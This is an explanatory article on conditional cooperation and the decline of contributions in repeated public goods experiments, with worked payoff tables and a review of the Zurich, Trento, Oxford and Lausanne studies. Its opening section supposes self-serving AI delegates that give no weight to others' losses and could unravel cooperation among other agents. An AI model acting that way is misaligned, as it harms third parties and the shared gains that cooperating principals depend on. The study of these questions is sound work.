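# Decay of cooperation among conditional cooperators, and whether a few self-serving AI agents could cause it

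## What happens to contributions in a repeated public goods experiment?

Conditional cooperation means contributing to a shared good only as much as other people do. Economists study it with the public goods game, in which each member of a group chooses how much money to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among all members, including those who put nothing in. When people play for several rounds, average contributions usually start near half of what they could give and then fall. A leading explanation is that groups contain both free riders, who contribute nothing whatever the others do, and conditional cooperators, who give less once they see how little some of the others are giving.

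If that explanation is right, it might apply to AI agents too. An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person or organisation, its principal, in dealings with others. Some delegates may be self-serving, meaning that they advance their principal's interest and give no weight to losses to others. A minority of these might make the cooperative delegates stop cooperating, as free riders seem to do in the laboratory. Each delegate that cooperated less would give others a reason to do the same. This self-reinforcing decline is called unraveling, and it is partial if it stops before cooperation reaches zero.

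### The game and its payoffs

The standard version has four players with 20 tokens each. They decide at the same moment how many tokens to put into the pot. A token kept is worth one token to its owner. A token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, including the one who gave it. So player *i*, who contributes *g*ᵢ, earns

πᵢ = 20 − *g*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used these numbers. The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return (MPCR), which is the amount each member, including the giver, gets back from one token put into the pot. This is the same as multiplying the pot by 1.6 and dividing it equally among four people. With a multiplier *r* and *N* players, the MPCR is *r*/*N*. The game is a social dilemma when *r* is between 1 and *N*, because each token in the pot then earns the group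 more than one token but returns less than one to the person who gave it. When *r* is above *N*, the giver profits too, so there is no dilemma.

Suppose each player gives either everything or nothing:

| Players who give all 20 | Each contributor earns | Each free rider earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – | 128 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 | 104 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| 0 | – | 20 | 80 |

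Each player earns 32 tokens if all four give everything and 20 if nobody gives, so the group does better when everyone contributes. But if one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three give theirs, she earns 44 and they earn 24 each. She gains 12 tokens, and the others lose 24 between them. A player who gives 20 tokens gets only 8 of them back, so giving everything costs her 12 whatever the others do. Each player therefore earns the most by giving nothing, and a group of players who care only about their own money should end up contributing nothing.

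If one member of a group of four free-rides, the other three are still better off all contributing than all keeping their money, since they earn 24 each instead of 20. With two free riders, the two remaining contributors earn only 16 each, less than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed.

### Repetition

In the repeated version, each player gets a new endowment every round and learns afterwards what the others gave, or at least the average. Repetition changes nothing for purely selfish players who know when the game ends and know that the others are selfish too. Nobody gives in the last round, because there are no later rounds in which others could respond. Giving in the second-to-last round can't change what happens in the last, so nobody gives then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

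Real players usually begin by contributing 40 to 60% of their endowment, according to *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), which takes the range from John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the experiments. With an endowment of 20 tokens, that is 8 to 12 tokens, and if everyone in the group gives 10, each player earns 26. Contributions then decline in almost all public goods experiments, according to Fischbacher and colleagues. As they approach zero, each player's earnings fall back towards the 20 tokens they could have had without the pot.

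Experimenters run the repeated game with either fixed or reshuffled groups, and the choice affects how they can interpret a decline in contributions. In fixed groups, the same four people play together throughout. A selfish player may have reason to give in early rounds, to keep the others giving, and to stop as the end approaches. A conditional cooperator is responding to three particular people. When the experimenter reshuffles the groups each round, players mostly face people they have not just played with. This removes most of the strategic reason for early generosity, and players learn from a bad round about the pool of players in general. Contributions typically fall under both arrangements, so reputation alone cannot explain the decline.

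### Sorting players into types

Contributions in a repeated game are poor evidence of what sort of player someone is. A low contribution in round six might come from a free rider, from a conditional cooperator who has just played with one, or from someone who expects strangers to contribute little. Fischbacher and colleagues avoided this problem by having people play only once and by using a variant of Reinhard Selten's 1967 strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others.

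The participants were 44 undergraduates in Zurich, none of them studying economics, who first had to answer ten control questions about the game correctly. Each person then chose an "unconditional" contribution and filled in a table with 21 rows, one for each average from 0 to 20 tokens, stating how much they would give if the other three group members contributed that average. A four-sided die picked one member of each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions.

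Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the fourth player wrote 5 in the row for that average. The pot holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each player, so the fourth earns 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2. Any row might be the one that counts, so people have a reason to take them all seriously. Nobody plays again, so there is no reputation to build. A player interested only in her own earnings should write zero in all 21 rows.

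Thirteen people did that. These free riders were about 30% of the sample, given as "a third" in the paper's abstract. Twenty-two people, half the sample, were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Six had hump-shaped tables, in which they nearly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens and gave less and less beyond that. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. There were no unconditional cooperators, who would contribute a high amount whatever the others did.

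The 22 conditional cooperators, half of the sample, typically gave somewhat less than the others' average. Only four matched it exactly in every row, and most of the rest deviated in their own favour. Across the group, 11.9% of entries were higher than the average they responded to. These imperfect conditional cooperators are as important as the free riders in explaining the decline, since a group made up entirely of them would still have trouble keeping its contributions steady.

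Ordinary contributions averaged 6.7 tokens, a third of the endowment and a little under the usual range. Conditional cooperators gave 8.4 on average and free riders 2.0, so the ordinary decisions broadly agree with the tables. It is a bit odd that the free riders gave anything. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that a selfish player might give to get the fourth player to give more, but the selfish player would gain only if the fourth player's table were very steep. One extra token raises the other three players' average contribution by a third of a token. If the fourth player matches that average exactly, the pot grows by one and a third tokens, and the giver gets back about 0.53 of a token.

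For the types to explain a decline over many rounds, people must also stay the same type throughout. The Zurich experiment provides little evidence that they do. In a questionnaire afterward, people filled in the table again, hypothetically, and gave almost the same entries. This suggests that they hadn't answered carelessly, but it cannot show whether ten rounds of disappointment would change their answers.

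### How well the shares hold up

Forty-four students are a small sample for a claim about human types, but the experiment has since been repeated many times. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 individual observations. Because researchers had not always classified players by the same rules, they tightened the definitions and reclassified everyone. The original result largely held. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern, free riding was frequent, and people who give a substantial amount regardless of what others give were very rare. The mix varies by place. In Russia, Herrmann and Thöni (2009), in *Measuring conditional cooperation*, found a share of conditional cooperators comparable to the Swiss one but a different distribution of the other types.

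The shares also depend a good deal on how the types are defined. Under the 2001 rules, a conditional cooperator is anyone whose entries show a strong enough positive correlation with the others' average. A player who always gives half of what the others give has a perfect correlation and so qualifies, though she would lower contributions in every round of a repeated game. The definition of a free rider, by contrast, is so strict that it excludes anyone who gives a single token in a single row. Some later researchers have instead counted anyone who never gives more than 25% of the endowment as selfish.

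*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* shows how much the classification rules can matter, using 265 people who answered an online questionnaire in Hungary. By the 2001 rules, 80.4% of them were conditional cooperators and 6.8% were free riders. The paper's own scheme counts people as cooperators only if they at least match the others. Of the sample, 42.6% matched exactly and another 16.6% always gave at least as much as the others' average. A further 13.6% moved with the others but never exceeded their average, and the paper calls them conditional free riders. The share of unconditional free riders, now defined as those who always stay below 25%, rose to 10.6%. Nobody in this sample stood to earn or lose money, so I would not read the high level of cooperation as a fact about Hungarians. Because the old category mixes these different types, a population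 in which half are "conditional cooperators" could sustain its contributions for a long time or lose them quickly.

Economists also disagree about why people fill in the table as they do, and some suspect that part of the pattern comes from confusion about which choices earn the most money.

### Cooperation in 125 countries

Most of this evidence comes from students in a few rich countries. *Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva, Chopra and Falk, 2026, *Science*) uses a much broader sample of 101,123 people in 125 countries and reports that 69% of people cooperate. The dataset is available as *Replication Data for: Homo cooperans* (Falk, Boneva and colleagues, 2026).

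They cooperated in a different task from the one in Zurich. *Replication instructions for: Homo cooperans* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2026) gives the wording. The survey paired each respondent with a stranger from the same country and, in the American version, let each of them choose between $100 and $70 for themselves. If both took the $70, a $400 donation went to fighting global warming. If only one did, that person gave up $30 and no donation followed.

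The choice was all or nothing, with one partner and one round, and the benefit went to a climate charity instead of back to the players. Someone who took the $100 may have distrusted the stranger or just not cared for the charity. *Global Evidence on Cooperation* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a randomly chosen half of the respondents, explains that the team decided on a yes-or-no choice after trials in six countries. A version that let people vary their contribution, which was closer to the laboratory game, had confused people in some of those countries.

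In 114 of the countries, participants were choosing over real money. The plan was to draw one of those countries at random and pay out the decisions of a tenth of its participants. Each person's choice therefore had about a 1 in 1,140 chance of counting, so the expected cost of choosing the $70 was less than three cents. People may well have answered as they would have for a certain payment, but some may have been generous only because the expected cost was so low.

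National rates ranged from 28% in Egypt to 91 or 92% in Sweden, Iceland and Taiwan. Andre and colleagues compared these rates with behaviour in an earlier study, in which students played four-player public goods games in a laboratory. Across the 13 countries covered by both studies, the relationship was positive but imprecise. It became clearer when they used only younger, educated respondents, who resemble the students. They found no correlation with an index drawn from more than 1,500 older cooperation studies, and attributed this to the mixture of methods in those studies.

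The 69% thus measures willingness to take a first cooperative step towards a stranger. It is not a second estimate of what the 50% from Zurich measures, because nobody in the survey filled in a table of responses, and it does not measure behaviour in later rounds. However, respondents' beliefs about other people are relevant to those rounds. After choosing, respondents guessed how many of 100 other people in their country would take the smaller amount, and their guesses were too low on average.

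In this task, respondents who think their partner is unlikely to cooperate have a reason to defect. If a respondent values the donation at *v* dollars and puts the chance of a cooperative partner at *p*, cooperating by taking the $70 makes sense when *p* × *v* is more than 30. At a chance of 69%, the donation has to be worth about $43 to her, and at 40% it has to be worth $75. Some people who would cooperate with a willing partner will defect because they underestimate their partner's willingness. Half of the sample received information before choosing, and Falk and colleagues report that it reduced the misperception and raised cooperation.

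## How can a group of conditional cooperators lose its cooperation?

In a repeated game, players learn after every round what the others gave, revise their expectations and choose again. One round's contributions therefore affect the next round's beliefs, so a misjudgment can affect later rounds, unlike in a one-off survey question. In *Social preferences, beliefs and the dynamics of free riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2010) measured how people form beliefs about others' contributions and how much they give based on those beliefs.

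### Tables and play from the same people

The participants were 140 undergraduates in Zurich, again none of them studying economics. Each filled in the strategy-method table from the 2001 experiment, with the same payoffs, and played ten rounds of the ordinary game in groups of four. The experimenters reshuffled the groups at random every round. In each round, participants chose a contribution and guessed the average contribution of the other three, earning a small bonus if the guess was within two tokens of the actual average. Then they saw their group's total contribution.

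Because each person completes both tasks, researchers can predict her contribution in every round. If her table lists 5 for an average of 8, and she guesses that the others will give 8 on average, her predicted contribution is 5.

The mix of types in the tables was close to the earlier one. Conditional cooperators made up 55% and free riders 23%. "Triangle" contributors, the new name for people with hump-shaped tables, made up 12%, and the other 10% fitted no pattern.

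In three of the six sessions people filled in the table first, and in the other three they played the ten rounds first. Comparing the two orders tests whether ten rounds of disappointment change people's answers, which the 2001 questionnaire could not do. Playing first made little difference. There were 14 free riders among those who filled in the table first and 18 among those who played first, and the two groups' tables did not differ significantly in steepness or average level.

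Contributions fell in all six sessions. A straight line fitted to them falls by 0.64 tokens a round, from 7.7 in round one to about 2 in round ten. Beliefs also fell, and average contributions were below average beliefs almost throughout.

### From one round to the next

The first step of the mechanism is how people update their beliefs. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated that

belief this round = 0.415 × others' average contribution last round + 0.569 × own belief last round + 0.118.

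People move their expectation a little under halfway towards what they have just seen. The weights on the previous expectation and the new observation add up to 0.984, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, and both were about the same in the first five rounds as in the last five. There is no sign that people become more pessimistic simply because time passes.

The second step is how people turn a belief into a contribution. Averaged over all 140 participants, the tables follow the line

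table entry = 0.956 + 0.425 × others' average contribution.

Someone with this average table gives 4.4 tokens when the others give 8. In the ten rounds, though, people gave more than their tables implied. The best description of their behaviour was

contribution = 0.242 × table entry + 0.666 × belief − 0.473,

which puts actual giving somewhere between the table and full matching of the belief.

If a player expected 8 tokens from the others and they gave 5, she would now expect 6.7. She would then give 3.8 under the average table, 6.7 under full matching, and 4.9 under the estimated rule.

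It is not obvious why people gave more in play than in their tables. Fischbacher and Gächter suggest that some participants may have been investing in cooperation by giving more early on to keep others' expectations high. This fits the timing, because people followed their tables more closely toward the end. When Fischbacher and Gächter left out the unclassified participants, the weight on the table entry was 0.385 in the first five rounds and 0.614 in the last five.

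### Ten rounds without a free rider

Putting the average table into the contribution rule gives a shorter version:

contribution ≈ 0.77 × belief − 0.24.

The following calculation applies these estimates to a group of four identical people, none of whom is a free rider. In round one, each expects the others to give an average of 8 tokens and also gives 8, the average first contribution in Zurich.

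| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each expects | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Each gives | 8.0 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

In round two everyone still expects the others to give about 8 tokens but gives only 5.9, because people with these preferences give less than they expect others to give. All four then see that the others gave 5.9, lower their expectations to 7.1 and again give less than they expect. Expectations fall by about 11% a round, and if the game went on, contributions would keep falling towards zero. Earnings fall from 24.8 tokens each in round one to 21.3 in round ten, only slightly more than they would have been without a pot.

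The big drop in round two comes partly from the starting point. People who follow the rule would give 8 tokens only if they expected others to give about 10.7. A group that starts with that belief declines more smoothly, to 7.1 in round two, 6.3 in round three and 2.7 in round ten. This is probably closer to what happened in Zurich, where the fitted trend in beliefs was still above 9 in round two.

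### Which step causes the decline?

Both steps affect contributions, so Fischbacher and Gächter ran simulations that replaced one or both with a rule people do not actually follow. Simulated players could contribute exactly what they believed others would give, instead of following the tables people had filled in. They could also hold naive beliefs, expecting the others to give exactly what those others had given in the last round. All the simulations started with the real choices and guesses from round one and used the real groupings.

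| How simulated players give | How they form beliefs | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Match their belief fully | Naively | Stay at about 8 |
| Match their belief fully | By the estimated rule | Stay at about 8 |
| Follow the real tables | Naively | Fall much faster than in the experiment |
| Follow the real tables, adjusted towards their beliefs | By the estimated rule | Fall almost exactly as in the experiment |
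| All follow the average table | Naively | Fall fast, then level off |
| All follow the average table | By the estimated rule | Fall much as in the experiment, then level off |

The first two rows isolate the effect of belief formation and show that beliefs fall because contributions fall. With full matching, replacing naive beliefs with the estimated rule changes almost nothing, since people who expected 8 and saw 8 will expect 7.99 next time. Even dropping the constant and taking the sum of 0.984 literally, belief formation could lower contributions by at most 14% over the nine remaining rounds.

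Contributions decline when people follow their real contribution tables instead of fully matching what others give. If they also expect each round to repeat the last, the decline is steeper than in real groups. Under that assumption, a group that starts at 8 tokens and follows the average table gives 4.4 in round two and 2.8 in round three, and ends up near 1.7. Real contributions fall more slowly because people keep part of their earlier, more hopeful belief about what others will give.

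In the last two rows, everyone has the same preferences, and the results are close to those with the real mix of types. They differ only near the end, when cooperation stops declining in groups of identical players but keeps falling in groups with the real mix, as it did among the participants.

The close fit in the fourth row is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fischbacher and Gächter estimated the belief rule and the contribution weights from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. The simulation also fits averages far better than individuals, with a correlation of only 0.46 between simulated and actual contributions. The comparisons between rows are better evidence, because the tables come from a separate task and full matching produces no decline under either way of forming beliefs.

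### Are free riders needed at all?

Cooperation can decline even without free riders, according to Fischbacher and Gächter, who conclude that "the presence of free riders just speeds up the decline." A group with no free riders would still lose most of its cooperation if each member gave a bit less than they expected from the others.

However, the simulations with identical players don't fully remove the free riders' influence. The players all follow the average table, which pools all 140 people, including the free riders' rows of zeros. No simulated player is a free rider, but each is less generous than if the free riders had been left out of the average.

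Leaving out the 32 of the 140 people whose tables were all zeros roughly corrects this. The average table of the other 108 is about 1.24 + 0.55 × others' contribution, which is still well short of full matching. If the ten-round calculation uses this line and again starts from a belief of 8, contributions fall from 8 to 2.8 tokens instead of 2.2. The 2.8 is approximate because the weights in the contribution rule still come from the whole sample, but the conclusion holds.

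Whether a group keeps cooperating depends on how closely its members match each other's contributions. Four people who match fully can keep contributing 8 tokens each indefinitely. The 2001 classification does not distinguish full matchers from people who match only in part.

Some experiments seem to contradict the claim that cooperation can decay without free riders. In an earlier version of the paper, Fischbacher and Gächter (2008) cite studies in which experimenters grouped contributors with contributors and free riders with free riders. Contributions largely stabilised in the groups without free riders. If imperfect matching were enough to ruin a group, contributions there should have fallen anyway. They may have stayed stable because the most generous people are probably also those who match most closely, and the equations allow cooperation to last much longer in groups of close matchers.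 Even so, the experiments make it hard to dismiss the effect of free riders.

### Cheap riding without feedback

A small experiment in Bari shows that imperfect matching lowers contributions only if people can see what the others do. In *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009) put 36 people in fixed groups of three for ten rounds, with an MPCR of 0.5. In each round, everyone guessed the others' contributions. Half learned their partners' total contribution and their own earnings after every round, and the other half learned nothing until the end.

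Average contributions fell from 35% of the endowment in round one to 14% in round ten when participants received feedback. Without feedback, contributions began at 39% and ended at 47%, with no significant trend. In both conditions, people gave less than they expected from their partners, by 8 percentage points with feedback and almost 10 without. Neugebauer and colleagues call this trying to "cheap ride" on the others.

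The two-step mechanism explains the difference well. People who give a little less than they expect others to give will do so every round, but their contributions fall only when they see others giving less than expected and lower their expectations. But people without feedback also couldn't see their earnings, so those with feedback may have been learning which choices earned them more.

People who received feedback also kept guessing that their partners would give more than they did, and the gap did not close over the ten rounds. Neugebauer and colleagues think contributions would probably have fallen faster if beliefs had been accurate. This agrees with the Zurich simulations, in which slow-moving beliefs delayed the decline.

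Some of the evidence is weak because the samples were small. Each condition had 18 people, and those who received feedback formed only six groups, so they provide only six independent observations.

### Optimists and pessimists

Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, find that some conditional cooperators start out optimistic about the others and some pessimistic, and offer this as an additional explanation for the decline in cooperation. If they are right, cooperation could decay even among people with no wish to give less than the others, because their initial expectations differed.

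Different beliefs alone do not make a group lose its cooperation, at least under the Zurich belief rule. Suppose that in a group of four full matchers, two expect the others to give 12 tokens and two expect 4, so the average contribution is 8. The optimists see the others give 6.7 on average, and the pessimists see 9.3. If each updates their belief about 42% of the way towards what they saw, the optimists next give 9.8 and the pessimists 6.2. The average stays at 8, and all four converge on it over the following rounds.

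Contributions fall only if people react unevenly. Optimists might cut their contributions sharply when others give less than expected, while pessimists are slow to raise their expectations when others give more. Or the pessimists might also be imperfect matchers, who match only part of the extra that others give. The Zurich equations would miss these differences because they apply a single average rule to everybody.

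### Selfish players who give early

Real free riders are less consistent than the ones described so far, who contribute nothing from the start. Fourteen percent of the Zurich participants gave zero in all ten rounds, fewer than the 23% with free-rider tables. Fischbacher and Gächter (2006) reported in a draft of the study that people with free-rider preferences contributed in the first half of the experiment.

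Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, show that a selfish player can gain by contributing early if some of the others reciprocate, because they will then give more later. As the game goes on, fewer rounds remain in which to benefit from this, so contributions decline. This can happen even when everyone knows who is selfish.

A selfish player can gain by contributing early in the game, but this incentive disappears near the end. Suppose a fixed group with the standard payoffs has one selfish player and three people who each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round. An extra token costs the selfish player 0.6, after the 0.4 she gets back from the pot. In the next round the other three together give one more token, which is worth 0.4 to her. In the round after that they still give two-thirds of a token more, because they are also responding to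 each other, and she gets another 0.27. She recovers the cost only if at least two rounds remain, so in a ten-round game she should contribute through round eight and then stop.

This works only if the matchers pass on more than 75% of each change they see. Otherwise, the token never earns her a profit, however long the game lasts. According to the average Zurich table, people pass on 42.5%, although they followed their beliefs more closely in actual play. Reshuffling the groups, as in Zurich, weakens the incentive further.

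Ambrus and Pathak ran experiments with a small chance of restarting the group after each set of ten rounds. Selfish players stopped contributing earlier than reciprocal ones, as the theory implies. The Bari results fit the theory less well, because players who give to influence others should give less when nobody will see it, yet contributions were higher without feedback. Both results could be right if a minority plays strategically and the average mostly reflects everyone else. In that case, a fixed group has more selfish members than its early contributions suggest.

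### Do the preferences themselves weaken?

All the Zurich simulations let beliefs change from round to round but keep people's tables, and so their willingness to reciprocate, fixed. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) tested this assumption more directly in *The stability of conditional cooperation* by having 134 people in Trento state their responses again in every round.

In their game, two players could each send the other 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Before learning who would move first, players stated what they would send as first mover and how they would respond, as second mover, to each of the three amounts. They played ten rounds with random partners.

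About two-thirds of the players began as conditional cooperators, much as in other experiments, but many did not stay that way. Andreozzi and colleagues called a player stable if her first-round strategy was also her most frequent one in the last five rounds. Of the 35 players who started as unconditional defectors, 27 were stable (77%), compared with 16 of the 54 who began by matching the first mover exactly (30%) and 16 of the 33 imperfect conditional cooperators (48%). Many players switched from matching the first mover to sending nothing regardless of what the first mover did, and almost none switched the other way.

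Falling expectations explain part of this decline. People who expected a generous first move, or a generous response to one, were more likely to play a conditionally cooperative strategy. But the odds of playing one still fell by about 16% a round after the researchers accounted for these beliefs. Since each strategy already includes a response to every amount, a player who only lowered her expectations would not need to change her strategy.

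Andreozzi and colleagues consider several possible reasons for the change. Reciprocators might refuse to cooperate even with a generous first mover once they realise how many other players would exploit one. Selfish players might learn that reciprocating earns them nothing. Or players might cooperate early on to protect their reputations, since they had some chance of meeting the same person again even though partners were random.

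In half of the sessions, first movers saw their partner's full set of responses, so they could tell who would have exploited them. People did not give up reciprocity any faster in those sessions, which is evidence against the idea that this knowledge turned them away from it. Andreozzi and colleagues take this as a sign that learning how the game works plays the larger role.

This is hard to reconcile with the Zurich finding that people filled in similar tables before and after ten rounds. The games differed, and the Trento players revised their strategies right after seeing each result, which may have made them think harder about what the strategies cost. The Zurich participants who played the ten rounds first were then given the table as a new experiment, with points worth five times as much, and may have treated it as a fresh start. If so, their tables would make their willingness to cooperate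 look more stable than it had been by round ten.

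## Are people reacting to free riders, or learning what pays?

Andreozzi and colleagues suspected that their players gave up reciprocity largely because they were learning how the game works. Other researchers explain the whole decline in cooperation this way. They think most people who contribute in the first round misjudge how contributing affects their earnings, and contribute less as they find out. If they are right, free riders have little to do with the decline.

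### Learning from one's own earnings

Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, call the learning explanation the confused learners hypothesis. It assumes that players mainly want money for themselves but start out unsure, or wrong, about how to get it. A player who can't tell whether contributing 0 or 20 tokens is better may well pick something in between, which would put first contributions near half the endowment. After each round she sees what she earned, and over time she notices that she earns more when she gives less.

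This is hard because most of what she earns depends on other people. Suppose that in the standard game she raises her contribution from 5 to 10 tokens, which costs her 3 tokens after the share she gets back from the pot. If the other three together give 10 more tokens in the same round, she receives 4 tokens from those and ends up one token better off than before. Going by her earnings alone, she would conclude that giving more pays.

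Burton-Chellew and West measure how easy a game is to learn by a player's influence, the share of the range of her possible earnings that she controls herself:

influence = (1 − MPCR) / [(1 − MPCR) + MPCR × (*N* − 1)].

The numerator is what she loses by giving everything instead of nothing, as a fraction of her endowment. The last term is the most that the other players can add to her earnings, also as a fraction of her endowment. With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. She can lose up to 12 tokens through her own choice and gain up to 24 from the others' choices. Influence is lower in larger groups and when the MPCR is higher. In simulations where groupmates behaved randomly, what a player gave was more closely linked to what she lost when influence was higher.

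### The rate of decline in 237 games

If people learn from their own earnings, contributions should fall faster in games that give players more influence. If they are reacting to unfairness, influence shouldn't matter, because someone who gives 10 tokens more than a free rider earns exactly 10 tokens less, whatever the group size or the MPCR.

Burton-Chellew and West tested this on 237 public goods games from 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. On average, contributions began at 49% of the endowment and fell by 2.4 percentage points a round, or about half a token out of 20. They fell faster in smaller groups and in games with a lower MPCR, and influence predicted the rate of decline better than group size and MPCR did as separate variables. Models that assumed altruistic players fitted less well, whether those players disliked unequal outcomes or tolerated free riders for longer when contributions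 benefited the group more.

Influence mattered less in games that showed players each groupmate's earnings, and contributions in those games generally fell faster. Anyone who understood the game could have worked out those earnings from the contributions. The pattern makes sense if people learn from others' results when their own are hard to read. But a resentful player might also react more strongly to unequal earnings on the screen than to ones she has to calculate, so the pattern doesn't clearly separate the two accounts.

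Games with an MPCR above 1 are a useful comparison because giving everything is best for both the giver and the group. In ten such games, the 255 participants began by giving about 66% of their money. Neither a selfish player who understood the game nor an altruistic one would hold back a third of her money. Contributions rose faster in games where influence was higher, although influence was low in all ten and the changes were small.

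The main comparison assumes that, in the altruistic models, the mix of types is the same at every group size and MPCR. If a higher return made more people cooperate conditionally, or made them match others more closely, contributions would fall more slowly in those games without any learning. Burton-Chellew and West object that social types would mean very little if their shares changed from game to game. The shares could still change, even if that made the types less useful for prediction.

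### A public goods game in disguise

Burton-Chellew and West had 216 people in Oxford play a public goods game without knowing it, to see how fast people learn from earnings alone. Each participant had 20 virtual coins a round and could put any number into a "black box", which returned some coins according to a formula with a fixed part and a chance part. The chance part actually came from what other participants put into their boxes. Afterwards, at most five people described the experiment in a way that could count as social, and 57% wrote that it was about risk, gambling or investing.

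| Players | MPCR | Influence | Contributions over 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | Fell from 46% to 15% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | Ended just over 50% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | Ended just over 50% |

The players in the first row didn't know there were other players, so they couldn't have been disappointed by free riders. Learning from earnings can therefore produce a decline in cooperation that looks much like the usual one.

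It is less certain that learning produces the usual decline in contributions. In *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) also compared play under limited information with play in the standard game. They concluded that simple learning cannot generate the pattern of contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and that confusion and learning do not fully explain the decline.

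The Oxford numbers give some support to this. Contributions fell by about 2 percentage points a round in the easiest box to learn, and by about 3.2 points a round in Fischbacher and Gächter's ten rounds in Zurich, even though influence there was only 33%. If the Zurich participants had learned only by trial and error, their contributions should have fallen more slowly than in the box. But they had read a full explanation of the payoffs, so they may have needed less experience to work out the rest.

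### Seeing earnings or seeing contributions

The Bari experiment did not show whether contributions fell because people saw how little their partners gave or because they saw their own earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, separated the two explanations. In Lausanne, 616 people played nine rounds of the standard game in fixed groups of four, and the researchers varied what players saw after each round.

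| What players saw | Groups | Fall per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions. The most telling comparison is between the second and fourth rows. A player who knows what she and the others gave can calculate her own earnings, so showing them to her gives her no new information. If everybody had understood the game, the two groups should have behaved alike, but contributions fell almost twice as fast when people also saw their earnings.

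The evidence that other people's contributions don't matter is weaker. Burton-Chellew and Guérin call the effect of seeing them negligible because contributions did not fall significantly faster when people saw them (second row) than when people saw nothing (first row). But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the confidence interval includes an effect of about 2.2 points a round, which is larger than the estimated effect of seeing earnings. Contributions also fell a good deal when people saw only what others gave, as the mechanism from Zurich implies.

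Before and after the nine rounds, everyone also played a single round with three computer players that contributed at random. Giving to them helps nobody, but in the first test 82% of participants gave something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. In the second test the average was between 27% and 35%, depending on the information people had received. Those who had seen nothing between the tests also gave less the second time. People must have learned something about the payoffs, or at least thought about them more carefully, because disappointment in other players cannot explain giving less to computers they knew would contribute at random.

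Their answers to direct questions fit this. Only 25% knew that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round is the same whatever the others give. When asked what motivated them when they played with people, 54% said making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% said avoiding unequal outcomes.

### Conditional cooperation with computers

The rising tables in the strategy method could come from players who wrongly believe that their best choice depends on what the others give. Some joint projects do work that way, because they fail unless enough people contribute, so contributing pays only if others do too. A selfish player who mistakes the public goods game for such a project will give more when the others give more, and her table will look just like that of someone who cares about fairness.

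Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, tested for this by having 845 people in Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computer players that contributed at random and earned nothing. Some did the computer task first, some did the task with people first, and some saw both at once. For the computer task, participants had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were grouped only with the computer.

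When playing with people, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators, compared with 69% when playing with computers. The average contribution was 34% of the endowment with people and 30% with computers, while the share of free riders was 10% with people and 17% with computers. Only 61 of the 845 participants (7%) cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing, as fair-minded players who understood the game would.

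The numbers prefilled on the form may have influenced some of the answers. When every row was prefilled with zero, 30% of people left them all at zero for the computers. When every row was prefilled with 20, only one of 64 people changed them all to zero.

People may give to computers for reasons other than confusion. They may reciprocate out of habit even where it makes no sense, or they may not believe that their partners are computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin accept both possibilities but point out that these also weaken the standard reading. If habit can lead people to reciprocate with a computer, it can also lead them to do so in a single anonymous encounter with a stranger, and the table then measures habit instead of a considered preference.

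We can't tell from these answers how much of the giving to people came from confusion, because someone who matches computers out of habit may still match people because she cares about them. Andreoni and Croson (2008), in *Partners versus Strangers*, describe how Andreoni tried in 1995 to separate confusion from a taste for cooperating. He paid some participants according to how their earnings ranked against other players' earnings. Under that rule, people gain nothing by cooperating with each other, so any contribution is probably a mistake. By comparing these participants with ordinary players, he attributed at least a third of all cooperation to confusion and at least 43% to a taste for cooperating. He also found that many people understood, well before they began to free ride, that it would earn them more. They first tried to get the others to cooperate and gave up when that failed.

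### Starting again

If contributions fall because people have learned that giving costs them money, contributions should stay low when the game restarts. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, tested this with groups of five, an endowment of 50 tokens and an MPCR of 0.5. After ten rounds he unexpectedly told participants that they would play ten more, but he stopped after three because of his budget.

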